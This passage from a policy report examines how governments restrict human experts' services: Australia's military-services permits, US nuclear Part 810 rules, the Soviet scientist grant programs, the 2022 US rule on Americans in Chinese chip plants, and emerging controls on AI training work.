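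The law still provides no way to detect people who never apply. The first charge under it, in April 2026, began with a referral from the defense department, according to the Australian Federal Police's *SA Army reservist charged with breaching Defence legislation* (2026). AAP's *Reservist charged with fighting in Ukraine granted bail* reported that the accused, a 25-year-old army reservist, allegedly served in Ukraine's military from May 2025 to January 2026. Police charged him less than three months after the alleged service ended, much faster than in the American cases. But Parliament had been worried about people helping China, and the first defendant allegedly fought for a country that Australia supports. A rule based on who the client is applies to everyone who works for a government outside the exempt list, regardless of how much harm the work does.

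Official publicity may make the law look broader than it is. *Thinking about working overseas?*, from the Australian Department of Veterans' Affairs, warns that permit requirements can reach people in universities and research, and that they cover advice, consultancy, research and training. But for people who have never worked in defense, the act covers only the listed kinds of training. A university engineer who reads the notice could easily turn down a lawful consulting job. In *Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets legislation* (2024), Peter West, the defense department's security chief, acknowledged effects on academia and research but called them proportionate to the risk.

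The act would miss much of the AI work that a government might want to stop. Suppose that Lena Ortiz, the engineer who writes efficient training code for a military laboratory in Beijing, were Australian and had never worked in defense. She would not need this permit, because she writes code for the laboratory and doesn't train people. If she had recently retired from the defense department, she would need a permit to work for the military laboratory but could join a privately controlled AI company without one. An AI version of the act could apply to former employees of frontier developers instead, with time limits based on how quickly their knowledge of training methods goes out of date. It would also have to cover work for private clients, who offer most of the lawful jobs.

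## Nuclear engineers and Soviet weapons scientists

Australia's permit law is new, but governments have tried to control expert help in the nuclear field since the early Cold War. The United States prosecutes people who assist foreign nuclear programs without permission, and in the 1990s it joined other governments in paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research.

### Permission to help a foreign reactor

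The penalty comes from the Atomic Energy Act. Section 57b requires Americans to get the energy secretary's authorization before they take part in producing special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, outside the United States. The Energy Department's Part 810 regulations apply to "all persons subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) and cover both direct and indirect participation. Power-station reactors make plutonium as they run, so an engineer may need permission to advise a foreign electricity company that has no interest in weapons.

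eCFR's *Generally authorized activities* sets out the classes of work that the department approves in advance. An engineer doesn't need to apply to work on a reactor in any country named in an appendix, as long as the job involves no sensitive nuclear technology. On certain conditions, a plant licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can share technology with a lawfully employed worker from an unlisted country. For other work, the engineer must apply for a specific authorization. J. Reece Roth, the professor convicted over his drone research, had no comparable advance approval when he wanted a Chinese student in his laboratory.

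Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalized American born in Taiwan, needed a specific authorization and did not have one. He owned a Delaware company and consulted for China General Nuclear Power, China's largest nuclear power company. A Chinese state commission controlled China General Nuclear, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General (2024), the watchdog at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. Ho recruited US-based nuclear experts to help the Chinese company. Courthouse News reported that he and the company arranged the experts' travel to China and their payments, and that at least one recruit worked for the TVA.

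Prosecutors charged Ho, his firm and the Chinese company in April 2016. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in January 2017. In August 2017 a judge in Knoxville sentenced him to 24 months in prison and a $20,000 fine, according to the Justice Department (2017). CNN (2017) described the prosecution as rare.

Ho insisted that he was not trying to help China make nuclear weapons, but the offense he admitted did not require that intent. Part 810 is therefore a closer model for AI than the American rules on weapons programs and foreign spy agencies, because it covers technical work even when the client's purpose is peaceful. A similar AI rule would apply to Lena Ortiz, the engineer who makes training runs more efficient, even if her client in Beijing only made chatbots. But few people outside the nuclear industry do work that resembles producing plutonium, while a ban on "indirect participation" in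 training advanced AI could cover a large share of the people who write software for data centers. Because Ho pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how far that phrase extends in the nuclear rule.

Detection was slow. Ho passed information to the Chinese authorities over 19 years, according to International Business Times' *Taiwanese-American engineer jailed for 2 years after leaking nuclear secrets to China*. Like Su Bin in the pilot cases, he was a recruiter. An engineer working alone to advise the Chinese company would have left investigators even less evidence.

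### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got past several kinds of controls on individuals. In the early 1970s he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Vetting and workplace rules did not keep him from seeing the centrifuge designs. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 knowing how the centrifuges worked and which firms supplied the parts, and he later led much of the country's enrichment program. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because the summons had never properly reached him.

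Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of engineers and traders in several countries. He confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the president pardoned him almost at once. By then only Pakistan could have punished him, and it had built its bomb partly with the technology he had taken.

Governments had more success stopping Khan's shipments than restricting Khan himself. In October 2003, they diverted a ship to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Khan's customers needed thousands of precisely made components as well as his advice, so customs officers could still intercept the parts after every control on him had failed. If he had been selling a cheaper way to train an AI model, there would have been no shipment to stop.

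### Paying weapons scientists to do other work

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its senior weapons scientists suddenly had little or no pay. Science center officials estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 of these scientists worked in the Soviet institutes. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Igor Domaradskij, a former director at the Obolensk germ-warfare institute, wrote in his memoir that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 because he was desperate for work. Prosecution could not solve this problem, because the United States had no legal authority over scientists like Domaradskij and Russia was in no condition to watch them all.

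The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began funding projects in 1994, and a sister center in Kyiv followed a year later. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes how the grants worked.

Scientists wrote a proposal for a civilian project, such as a cancer drug or a method of cleaning up pollution, and submitted it through their institute to their own government. If the government approved, it certified which team members were senior weapons scientists, and the center passed the proposal to the countries that might fund it. In Washington, the State, Defense and Energy departments checked that the science was sound and could not help a weapons program. They turned down a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites at once because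 it could also have launched several warheads. They generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half the team. Money was short even for good proposals. Before one board meeting in 2001, American reviewers found that 92 of 148 proposals met their criteria, and the State Department funded 31.

The center paid scientists directly into their personal bank accounts, so the money did not pass through their institutes. Senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average worker in Russia earned about $4. Full-time work at those rates paid less than $5,000 a year.

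By the end of 2000, the United States had funded work for about 9,700 senior scientists at the two centers. GAO estimated that this was 12 to 32 percent of the target population. The range was wide because nobody knew how many such scientists there were. Counting all donors, the total was about 21,000. The Moscow center kept growing. The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) reports that the center spent more than $860 million from 1994 to 2012, on about 2,760 projects with 74,000 participants. That is under $12,000 per participant, including equipment and overheads, though many participants were junior staff.

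The center's contracts did not forbid scientists to build weapons, although it is often remembered as paying them not to. GAO found that project agreements let participants keep working for their institutes, including on Russian nuclear weapons. Three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000 spent 100 days or fewer on them. Auditors could examine time sheets and interview people about the project, usually after giving at least 20 days' notice, but they had no right to ask what anyone did for the rest of the year. The most serious violation officials in Kyiv could recall was a scientist who had billed for time in the hospital. The funders paid for part of a scientist's working year and hoped that this would be enough to keep him from moving abroad.

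These programs also had trouble paying the right people. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that, in a similar Energy Department program, more than half of about 6,450 paid scientists had never claimed any weapons experience. About 970 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, which was close to the opposite of the program's aim of winding down a dangerous profession. A critic quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011) similarly argued that the Moscow center's support for weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good the center did.

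In August 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree announcing Russia's withdrawal from the center, and its Moscow office closed in July 2015, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. Russian security agencies had long worried that the center exposed the country to espionage, and officials disliked its tax-free status. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* adds that the Russian government considered the center's work done, because most Soviet-era scientists had retired or died and the state was funding science again. The center had always needed the consent of the government whose scientists it paid. Four Russian military biology institutes, for example, never submitted a proposal, so the center never reached their staff.

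The center moved to Astana, in Kazakhstan, and became a more ordinary science funder. ISTC (2025) announced that in December 2025 its board approved research on hydrogen production and on how wild cereals adapt to radioactive contamination. The United States ordered its withdrawal from the Kyiv center in January 2026, but Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) does not list the Astana center.

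### Whether the grants kept anyone at home

Nobody counted how many scientists went to work for hostile governments, so we can't directly measure how many the grants stopped. The best substitute for a count is a survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin. They wrote in a policy memo for the research network PONARS Eurasia that they had seen no evidence the programs were effective.

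For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied and failed, and 38 percent had never applied. A fifth of the respondents said they would consider working in a "rogue" state.

*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's account of Ball's December 2004 lecture, reports that 21 percent of the scientists surveyed were likely to consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. Among grant recipients, 12 percent were likely to consider it, compared with 25 percent of those who had never applied or had been turned down. (Two groups of equal size would average 18.5 percent, not 21, so the published figures may involve missing answers or statistical adjustments.) Older scientists, women and people living around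 Moscow were less willing to go. Past weapons work made no difference.

Sixty-one percent of the scientists surveyed said that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more civilian work. Most felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research. Most also favored controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. That is encouraging for anyone designing a services rule, although some of them had never done weapons research and were approving limits that would not apply to them.

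Ball concluded that "the programs work". The gap between 12 and 25 percent is large, but the grants may not have caused all of it, because the two groups probably differed before the grants. A scientist with foreign colleagues and good English was more likely to win a Western grant, and also had better job options than North Korea. American reviewers added to this difference by screening out institutes that worked with Iranian scientists in sensitive fields. Some of the people with the easiest route to Iran therefore could not get American grants, and they would have raised the figure for the unfunded group even if the money had no effect.

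The answers may also be biased. The Moscow center's program funded the survey, so a scientist who hoped for another grant had a reason to avoid mentioning Iran. Scientists who said they would consider a job would also not necessarily have taken one.

One comparison supports Ball's reading. Western grantees were less willing to leave than scientists who had won only Russian grants. Both groups had succeeded in getting funding, so general ability is less likely to explain the difference, though foreign contacts still could. A stronger test would compare applicants who barely won a Western grant with those who barely missed one, since they should be much more alike.

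The sample also left out the core of the nuclear weapons complex, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. An earlier survey by the Russian social scientist Valentin Tikhonov covered five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001) reported from that survey that a significant percentage of the experts there might sell their services. The grants probably reduced temptation, but by less than half, and perhaps least among the people who mattered most.

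### Paying AI researchers to stop

If *The Closing Window* is right about how few people can advance frontier AI, an AI version of the Moscow center would have fewer people to pay than the tens of thousands the science centers tried to reach. But failing to reach some of them would matter more. A weapons scientist who went to Iran still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes large plants to produce, and inspectors and satellites have a good chance of finding those plants. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and an expert like Ortiz can do more with the same number of chips.

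Pay is the more obvious difference. The Soviet scientists had lost their incomes, so $22 a day was attractive. AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, and in 2025 the press reported that Meta had made a few of them offers worth more than $100 million. Paying 2,000 frontier researchers an average of $1 million a year to work on something else would cost a government $2 billion a year, more than twice what the Moscow center spent in its first eighteen years.

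A rich government could afford this, but it might not get much for the money. An AI company that lost a researcher to the program could use her salary to hire someone else. The payments would also make frontier research a more attractive career, since anyone who got far enough could later collect money for leaving it. The Russian institutes that recruited young scientists with American money responded to a much smaller incentive. Some researchers would refuse any amount, because they want to build the technology or think that others probably wouldn't build it more safely.

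Paying researchers makes more sense after a government has banned their work. If frontier training became illegal, the researchers who did it would be in roughly the position of Soviet weapons scientists in 1992, with rare skills and no lawful employer for them at home. The offer would then have to beat other software jobs and laboratories in countries without the ban, but not the salaries that companies at home had paid for frontier training. MIRI's draft treaty banning some AI research cites the science centers as a precedent.

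The contracts would need to be stricter than the Moscow ones. AI companies' employment records could show who had worked on frontier models more reliably than applicants' own accounts. Full-time posts would leave less time for a second job, and recipients could agree to disclose any other technical work. But a researcher with a laptop and access to someone else's computers could still break that promise in the evenings, and an auditor who came once a year with three weeks' notice would be unlikely to catch her.

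## The 2022 rule on Americans working in Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 the United States tried to get its own experts to stop working in Chinese chipmaking, but offered them nothing like the science centers' grants. A new Commerce Department rule required US persons to get a license before helping Chinese plants make advanced chips, even if all the equipment was foreign. Fortune (2022) called this the first time that export controls on China had extended to people, although Section 744.6 already restricted Americans' work for Chinese military intelligence.

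BIS announced the personnel provision on October 7 as a small part of a large package that also included new controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. The provision took effect five days later.

### From weapons programs to chip plants

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the 2022 rule under existing authority. A 1994 executive order directed the Commerce Department to keep regulating US persons whose activities could contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). Section 744.6 carries out that order. Its main prohibitions depend on what a person knows, but it also lets BIS notify US persons that they need a license for an activity that "could involve" support for a weapons program. BIS can notify one person by letter or everyone by amending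 the regulations.

In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notified everyone that Americans need a license to help Chinese plants make advanced chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argues that these chips speed up the calculations needed to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian industry to the armed forces, makes it hard to tell which products are for weapons. An American who helps a plant make advanced chips could therefore be helping a weapons program without knowing it, so BIS concluded that she should need a license even if she cannot find out what the chips are for.

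The rule used a technical threshold instead of requiring proof of a weapons purpose. It covered plants making processors at the 16/14-nanometer generation or beyond, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometers or less, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. This threshold is far easier to check than a customer's intentions, but it also covers a lot of peaceful work, since flash memory stores data in ordinary phones and computers. CSET pointed out that BIS had treated help for an advanced chip plant the same in law as help for a nuclear weapon. It called whether this was wise a critical topic of debate and did not take a side.

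BIS seems to have expected people to stop working rather than apply for licenses. It estimated that the new controls on chips and computers would bring in 1,600 extra license applications a year, and that the main personnel provision would bring in only five. Officials would review applications for Chinese-owned plants with a presumption of denial, so few engineers had much reason to apply.

### What an American could no longer do

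The 2022 text listed three activities: sending foreign-made items to a covered plant, facilitating such a delivery, and servicing the items. It was unclear whether Section 744.6's much wider definition of "support", which includes ordinary employment, also applied to chip plants. *Sweeping US Export Controls on Semiconductor, Supercomputer Manufacturing in China* (2022), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, described the restrictions on US persons as "extremely broad and vague".

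On October 28, 2022, three weeks after announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security published *FAQs for Interim Final Rule*, which stated that the new provision applied to people who authorize deliveries to a covered plant, carry them out, or service the equipment. It did not apply to clerical work, such as arranging shipments or preparing financial documents, or to development or production work not directly related to supplying or servicing specific items. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review said it would have been helpful to know about the clerical exemption on October 7, when the rule was announced.

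The second exemption matters more. Suppose an American engineer at a Chinese memory company investigates why too many chips on each wafer fail. If she doesn't approve equipment deliveries or maintain the machines, the guidance suggests that she needs no license under the 2022 provision. Her American boss does need one to approve the purchase of a Japanese machine for the plant. BIS read the rule as restricting services only if they were connected to a particular machine, part or piece of technology. That is considerably narrower than the ban on Americans working in advanced Chinese chip production that news reports often described.

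The older weapons prohibitions and the ordinary controls on sharing technology would still apply to the engineer.

Whether someone needed a license could depend on which building a production line was in, because BIS treated each building as a separate plant. If a company made 14-nanometer and 28-nanometer chips in the same building, the rule covered both lines. If it made them in different buildings on one campus, the rule covered only the 14-nanometer line. An American repairing a machine used for 28-nanometer chips therefore had to know which other chips were made in that building.

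People could not easily avoid the rule by claiming ignorance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) confirmed that the rule applied only to people with knowledge. But for specialized chipmaking equipment and materials, it was enough to know that a Chinese plant would use them to make chips, even if the person didn't know whether the chips were advanced. The bureau also warned that it would consider what an executive should have known, and that keeping information from executives to avoid the license requirement could itself be a violation.

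### The exemptions added in 2023

The revised rule took effect in November 2023. Its most important change exempted individuals working for companies based in the United States or partner countries. BIS wanted to remove a reason for those companies to avoid employing Americans. Under the original rule, a Japanese equipment maker could send a Japanese engineer to repair a machine in Shanghai but needed a license to send an American colleague. If it had sent the Japanese engineer instead, the American would have lost work and the Chinese plant would still have had its machine repaired.

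BIS also left it to allied governments to control their own companies. But a commenter said no ally had warned its citizens that helping a Chinese chip plant could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction, and BIS did not dispute this in its published reply.

Other exemptions covered assembly, testing and packaging that do not change a chip's technology level, and the servicing of certain advanced machines in plants that do not make advanced chips. At the same time, BIS extended the rule beyond China and Macau to other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule now mainly affects Americans who work for Chinese companies, while most of the visiting repair engineers it first affected are exempt.

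### Who left

Equipment companies reacted first. Asia Times cited a Taiwanese news site's report that American engineers from two US companies, KLA and Lam Research, and Japan's Tokyo Electron began leaving Chinese chip plants within days of the announcement. Naura, a large Chinese equipment maker, told its American engineers to suspend work, according to *China's Top Chip Toolmaker Directs U.S. Engineers to Suspend Work* in Tom's Hardware.

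Reuters' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022), citing the Financial Times, reported on October 24 that Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main maker of flash memory, had asked American staff in core technical jobs to leave. Several had already left, though the total was unclear. Some of the staff asked to leave had reportedly been key to the company's advances in flash memory, according to Thubron's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company*. YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, who held an American passport, had stepped down shortly before the rule came out, so the rule cannot have been the whole cause of his departure. Two people attributed it to growing pressure from Washington, according to Fudzilla's *Yangtze Memory Technologies forces US employees to leave*.

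The reports about YMTC came four days before BIS explained which activities the rule covered. Some of the engineers who left may have been doing work that needed no license.

The best available count is of people the rule put at risk. The Wall Street Journal searched company filings and websites and found at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 publicly traded Chinese chip companies, as Mezha.Media reported. Almost all had come to China after years in Silicon Valley. The count omits ordinary engineers, permanent residents and private companies such as YMTC. Fortune estimated that the rule might affect hundreds of executives and professionals. No one seems to have published a total for resignations or changes of citizenship.

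Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai company whose machines etch circuits into silicon, adjusted in several ways. Two American citizens gave up their status as "core technical personnel", which reduced that group from nine people to seven. *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*, by Shen, reports that both remained employees. *Tech war*, by Zhang, reports that three directors, two of them American citizens, also left the board. The company cited "personal reasons" for all four Americans. BIS later advised Americans at multinational companies that they could simply exclude themselves from restricted activities. A change of job title might be part of doing that, but it doesn't show how much the two employees' daily work changed.

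AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, gave up his American citizenship instead. He had spent two decades at Intel, Lam Research and Applied Materials before starting the company in 2004. AMEC's annual report for 2022 listed him as American and its 2024 report as Chinese, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). In January 2026 he announced that he would sell some of his shares to pay taxes connected with the change. As chairman, he would have struggled to stay out of decisions about delivering advanced equipment. The rule probably influenced him, but it was not the only pressure, since the Pentagon also listed AMEC as a Chinese military company for most of 2024.

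His case shows a weakness in rules based on citizenship. Such a rule can lead a person who values his job more than his passport to give up his citizenship, which ends the rule's authority over him. When Yin changed nationality, he kept his expertise, and the United States lost most of its remaining legal hold over his work in Shanghai.

### Whether the departures slowed Chinese chipmaking

YMTC's later results can't show the effect of losing American engineers alone, because the company lost its machines in the same month. Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory* reported that American suppliers withdrew while they studied the rules, and that YMTC could probably keep some production lines running on stockpiled components. In November 2022, TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up* warned that the company's attempt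 to catch up with foreign rivals might fizzle, but this forecast doesn't separate the effects of the two losses either.

YMTC did try to hire replacements. A week after the announcement, according to the Yole Group, it was still recruiting new graduates and offering them the right to buy homes in Wuhan at 40 percent below the market price. Graduates cannot quickly take over from engineers with decades of experience at American companies. But YMTC could at least look for staff in China, while it had no Chinese source for many of its most advanced machines.

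AMEC's case is slightly better evidence because the two kinds of control had opposite effects on it. Restrictions on foreign equipment gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy from AMEC, while the personnel rule made it harder for AMEC to use its American experts. Caixin reported that AMEC's revenue grew 43.9 percent in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier. The personnel rule evidently did not cripple the company, but it may have slowed the development of new machines, which would not show up in sales figures for years. In any case, AMEC kept Yin and at least two of the Americans.

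The equipment controls could already block deliveries and spare parts for machines made by American companies, so the personnel rule made a legal difference mainly when an American delivered or maintained a machine outside American jurisdiction, or approved its purchase. The 2023 exemptions then removed much of the maintenance work from the rule. Its lasting legal effect is therefore probably small compared with that of the equipment controls, although some companies may have permanently lost experienced staff because of the shock of October 2022.

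A better test would compare Chinese plants that depended equally on American machines but employed different numbers of Americans. If the plants with more Americans fell further behind, the personnel rule would be the more likely explanation. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

### Engineers under false names

China also had access to experts whom the American rule did not bind. The most important machines in advanced chipmaking use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. It has never sold one in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, according to two people with knowledge of the project.

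China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019. Signing bonuses started at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), and recruits could also get help buying a home. Recruiters particularly wanted Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired, because they had sensitive knowledge and fewer professional obligations. One veteran Chinese engineer from ASML received a signing bonus and an identity card with a false name. Inside the laboratory, he recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases.

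These engineers were not necessarily evading the American rule. A Chinese citizen who retired from ASML in the Netherlands and moved to Shenzhen was not a US person, so he needed no American license for his work. Reuters also heard that China had given passports to some naturalized citizens of other countries and let them keep both nationalities, although it officially prohibits dual citizenship. A second passport would not by itself exempt an American from Section 744.6, but working under a false name could make him much harder to detect.

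ASML had little power to stop its former staff. European privacy laws limit its ability to track them, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce across borders. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and kept operating in Beijing with government support, according to court documents.

The people Reuters interviewed said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, which strongly supports the idea that governments should pay attention to expertise. But the prototype also shows how much experts still depend on equipment. It can generate the right kind of light, yet at the time of the report it had not produced a working chip, and the team had struggled to obtain precision optics like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government's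 target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters' sources said export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years, though they did not distinguish restrictions on people from restrictions on equipment.

Taiwan and South Korea have also tried to restrain their own chip engineers. In 2022 Taiwan made economic espionage involving core technologies a crime and began requiring some people who work on those technologies with government funding to get approval before visiting China. A South Korean law from the same year lets companies ask designated specialists to agree not to join foreign competitors. Both countries' rules are based on what someone learned in a particular job, while the American rule depends on citizenship, residence and location. None of the three would normally cover a Chinese engineer who learned his trade in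 the Netherlands. The Dutch government told Reuters that it was developing personnel screening for "knowledge institutions". Screening could keep some people away from sensitive technology, but it could not stop former employees from using what they already know.

### Compliance without prosecutions

No individual seems to have been publicly penalized for breaking the 2022 personnel provision. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) highlights three chip-related cases, all against companies over exported items. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million over sales linked to a Chinese military university. Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over manufacturing equipment, and BIS fined Bosch about $36 million over products for Huawei. The review covers only a selection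 of cases, so a minor or unpublished action against an individual is possible.

A prosecutor would have trouble making such a case. The work takes place inside Chinese plants, where American investigators cannot inspect maintenance logs or interview staff. The defendant might live in China and, like the pilot Gerald Brown, be out of reach until he came home. Prosecutors would also have to connect him to one of the covered acts, which would be hard if he mostly gave advice. BIS may get more resources for such cases. It received an extra $44 million for enforcement and related technology protection in fiscal 2026 and has asked for a further $215 million for 2027, but more agents in the United States would still not have access to the plants.

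Employers could act without any of this evidence. YMTC knew which of its staff were American and what they did, and it began removing them within about two weeks. Removing staff in October does more to interrupt a transfer of skill than an indictment years later, like Daniel Duggan's. BIS called corporate compliance "the keystone of effective controls".

The companies had their own reasons to comply. American equipment makers risked large fines and needed licenses for other business. A Chinese chipmaker that still wanted foreign machines had reason to avoid provoking Washington further. BIS later warned that it might add foreign companies to its Entity List if they directed Americans to carry out restricted work. A Chinese employer therefore risked having its access to American goods restricted, even if American prosecutors could never reach its staff.

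Fear of breaking an unclear rule also made companies give up lawful work. One commenter told BIS that a supplier that could not tell whether a plant was covered would most likely abandon the sale or lose the business while waiting for a license. Another company said it had told its engineering team to stop all operations. Both comments concerned the equipment provisions, but BIS expected reactions to the personnel rule to follow a similar pattern, with fewer problems once it had published guidance. BIS acknowledged the risk of overcompliance and said it regretted that companies had paused or ended activities the rule did not restrict.

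This leaves regulators with a difficult choice between a clear rule and a vague one. If BIS had published its narrow reading on October 7, YMTC might have kept some of its American engineers by taking them off equipment decisions and maintenance. The vague rule probably removed more expertise from Chinese industry, but it did so partly by pushing people out of jobs that the government had no stated reason to forbid.

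Employers' cooperation may also weaken as China replaces foreign equipment. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) reported, citing one source, that China had begun mass-producing deep-ultraviolet machines, which are older technology than EUV. The maker reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, and the machines were still far from matching ASML's. Chinese chipmakers will therefore depend on foreign suppliers for some time, but they will have slightly less reason to dismiss American engineers with each domestic machine that works.

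A rule on AI researchers that relied on employers would have the same uneven effect. A Chinese AI company that sells its products abroad or rents American computing power might dismiss an American researcher as quickly as YMTC did. A secret government laboratory like the one in Shenzhen would have good reason to keep her and give her a false name.

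## Bans on AI work across the US–China border

The United States has no rule for AI researchers like its 2022 rule for chip engineers. An American can lawfully help a Chinese company train a large model, provided she knows of no link to weapons or military intelligence. Officials and legislators in Washington have proposed restricting such help, and the Chinese government has begun to control when its own AI experts may leave the country. These measures come from the rivalry between the two countries and affect which one benefits from a researcher's skill, but they do not limit how dangerous her work may be.

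### What American law already forbids

Section 744.6, the Commerce Department's rule on US persons, covers AI work done for a prohibited client or purpose, even though it does not mention AI. For example, it covers adapting a freely downloadable model for a Chinese missile program. CSET explains that under the arms regulations, using an AI system to help a foreign person develop a better weapon is a defense service, even if the system is not export-controlled.

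BIS can also target a single AI researcher by using its power to notify individuals. Officials can give this notice orally, though the eCFR text requires them to confirm it in writing within two working days.

Export controls leave much AI work unrestricted. CSET points out that they do not cover people who develop AI without knowledge or notice that it could support a weapon, foreigners who work abroad with foreign technology, or work done entirely inside the United States with no foreign persons involved. A team of Americans in San Francisco can therefore train a model with any dangerous ability without BIS's permission, though other laws would apply if they used it to build a weapon. If a Chinese citizen joins the team, the deemed-export rules may restrict which unpublished technology her colleagues can show her, but they do not restrict what the team builds.

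BIS did try to control some finished models through its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licenses to export certain models' weights. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS announced on May 13, two days before companies had to comply fully, that it was rescinding the rule. In mid-2026 the rule was still in the regulations, but BIS was not enforcing it.

### The May 2025 guidance on AI training

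The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published guidance that covers researchers' services on the day it abandoned the Diffusion Rule. Its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warns that a US person may need a license to perform "any contract, service, or employment" that she knows may assist the training of AI models for a party headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

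That sentence alone would cover Lena Ortiz's work for an ordinary commercial client in Beijing, but the guidance applies only if she also knows that the model will serve a weapon of mass destruction or military intelligence. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes this as a two-step test. Ortiz must first look into the Chinese client, which is a warning sign, and then decide whether she has "knowledge" of a prohibited use.

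The guidance therefore leaves Ortiz free to take the job, but makes it harder for her to claim ignorance later. It also sets no minimum size for a model. It describes training as feeding large amounts of data into a model while algorithms evaluate and improve its performance, which covers both a speech-recognition program and the most capable models.

BIS also threatened clients, as it did in the chip industry. It warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List, its list of restricted parties, for training models that could support these uses, even if nobody had broken the export rules.

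BIS does not seem to have brought a public case against any individual over the conduct that the guidance describes.

### The proposals of July 2024

Before the guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had proposed a much wider services rule. In December 2022 Congress gave BIS power over Americans' work for foreign "military, security, or intelligence" services; the earlier law mentioned only military intelligence. In July 2024 BIS proposed using that power to cover support for ordinary military users, military production and civilian intelligence agencies. A second proposal, summarized in Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security July 2024* (2024), covered support for certain foreign security bodies and added controls on facial recognition technology.

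These proposals would have filled a gap. An American who writes supply-planning software for a Chinese army unit may not need a license today, because she may not be helping with a weapon, a listed military item or military intelligence. The first proposal could have required her to get one.

At the same time, the State Department proposed redefining defense services and listing particular military, cyber and intelligence services that Americans could not provide without authorization. According to the National Law Review, the new definition would have explicitly included consulting and covered help with "disabling" or "degradation" as well as with making and using things. In the case of Project Raven, the Emirati hacking operation, prosecutors had to treat managing a team of hackers as help with listed intelligence equipment. Listing cyber services could have made that step unnecessary.

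BIS had not written either of its proposals into Section 744.6 by August 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* reported that the Commerce Department expected to issue the rule on military and intelligence users in August 2025. The same firm's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* shows that the department's 2026 agenda still lists it as a proposed rule expected within a year, so BIS may intend to propose it again before making it final. The status of the foreign-security proposal is less clear. BIS withdrew a planned rule on crime-control items, which may or may not have been part of the same effort. The State Department does not appear to have finalized its proposal.

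### Senator Hawley's bill

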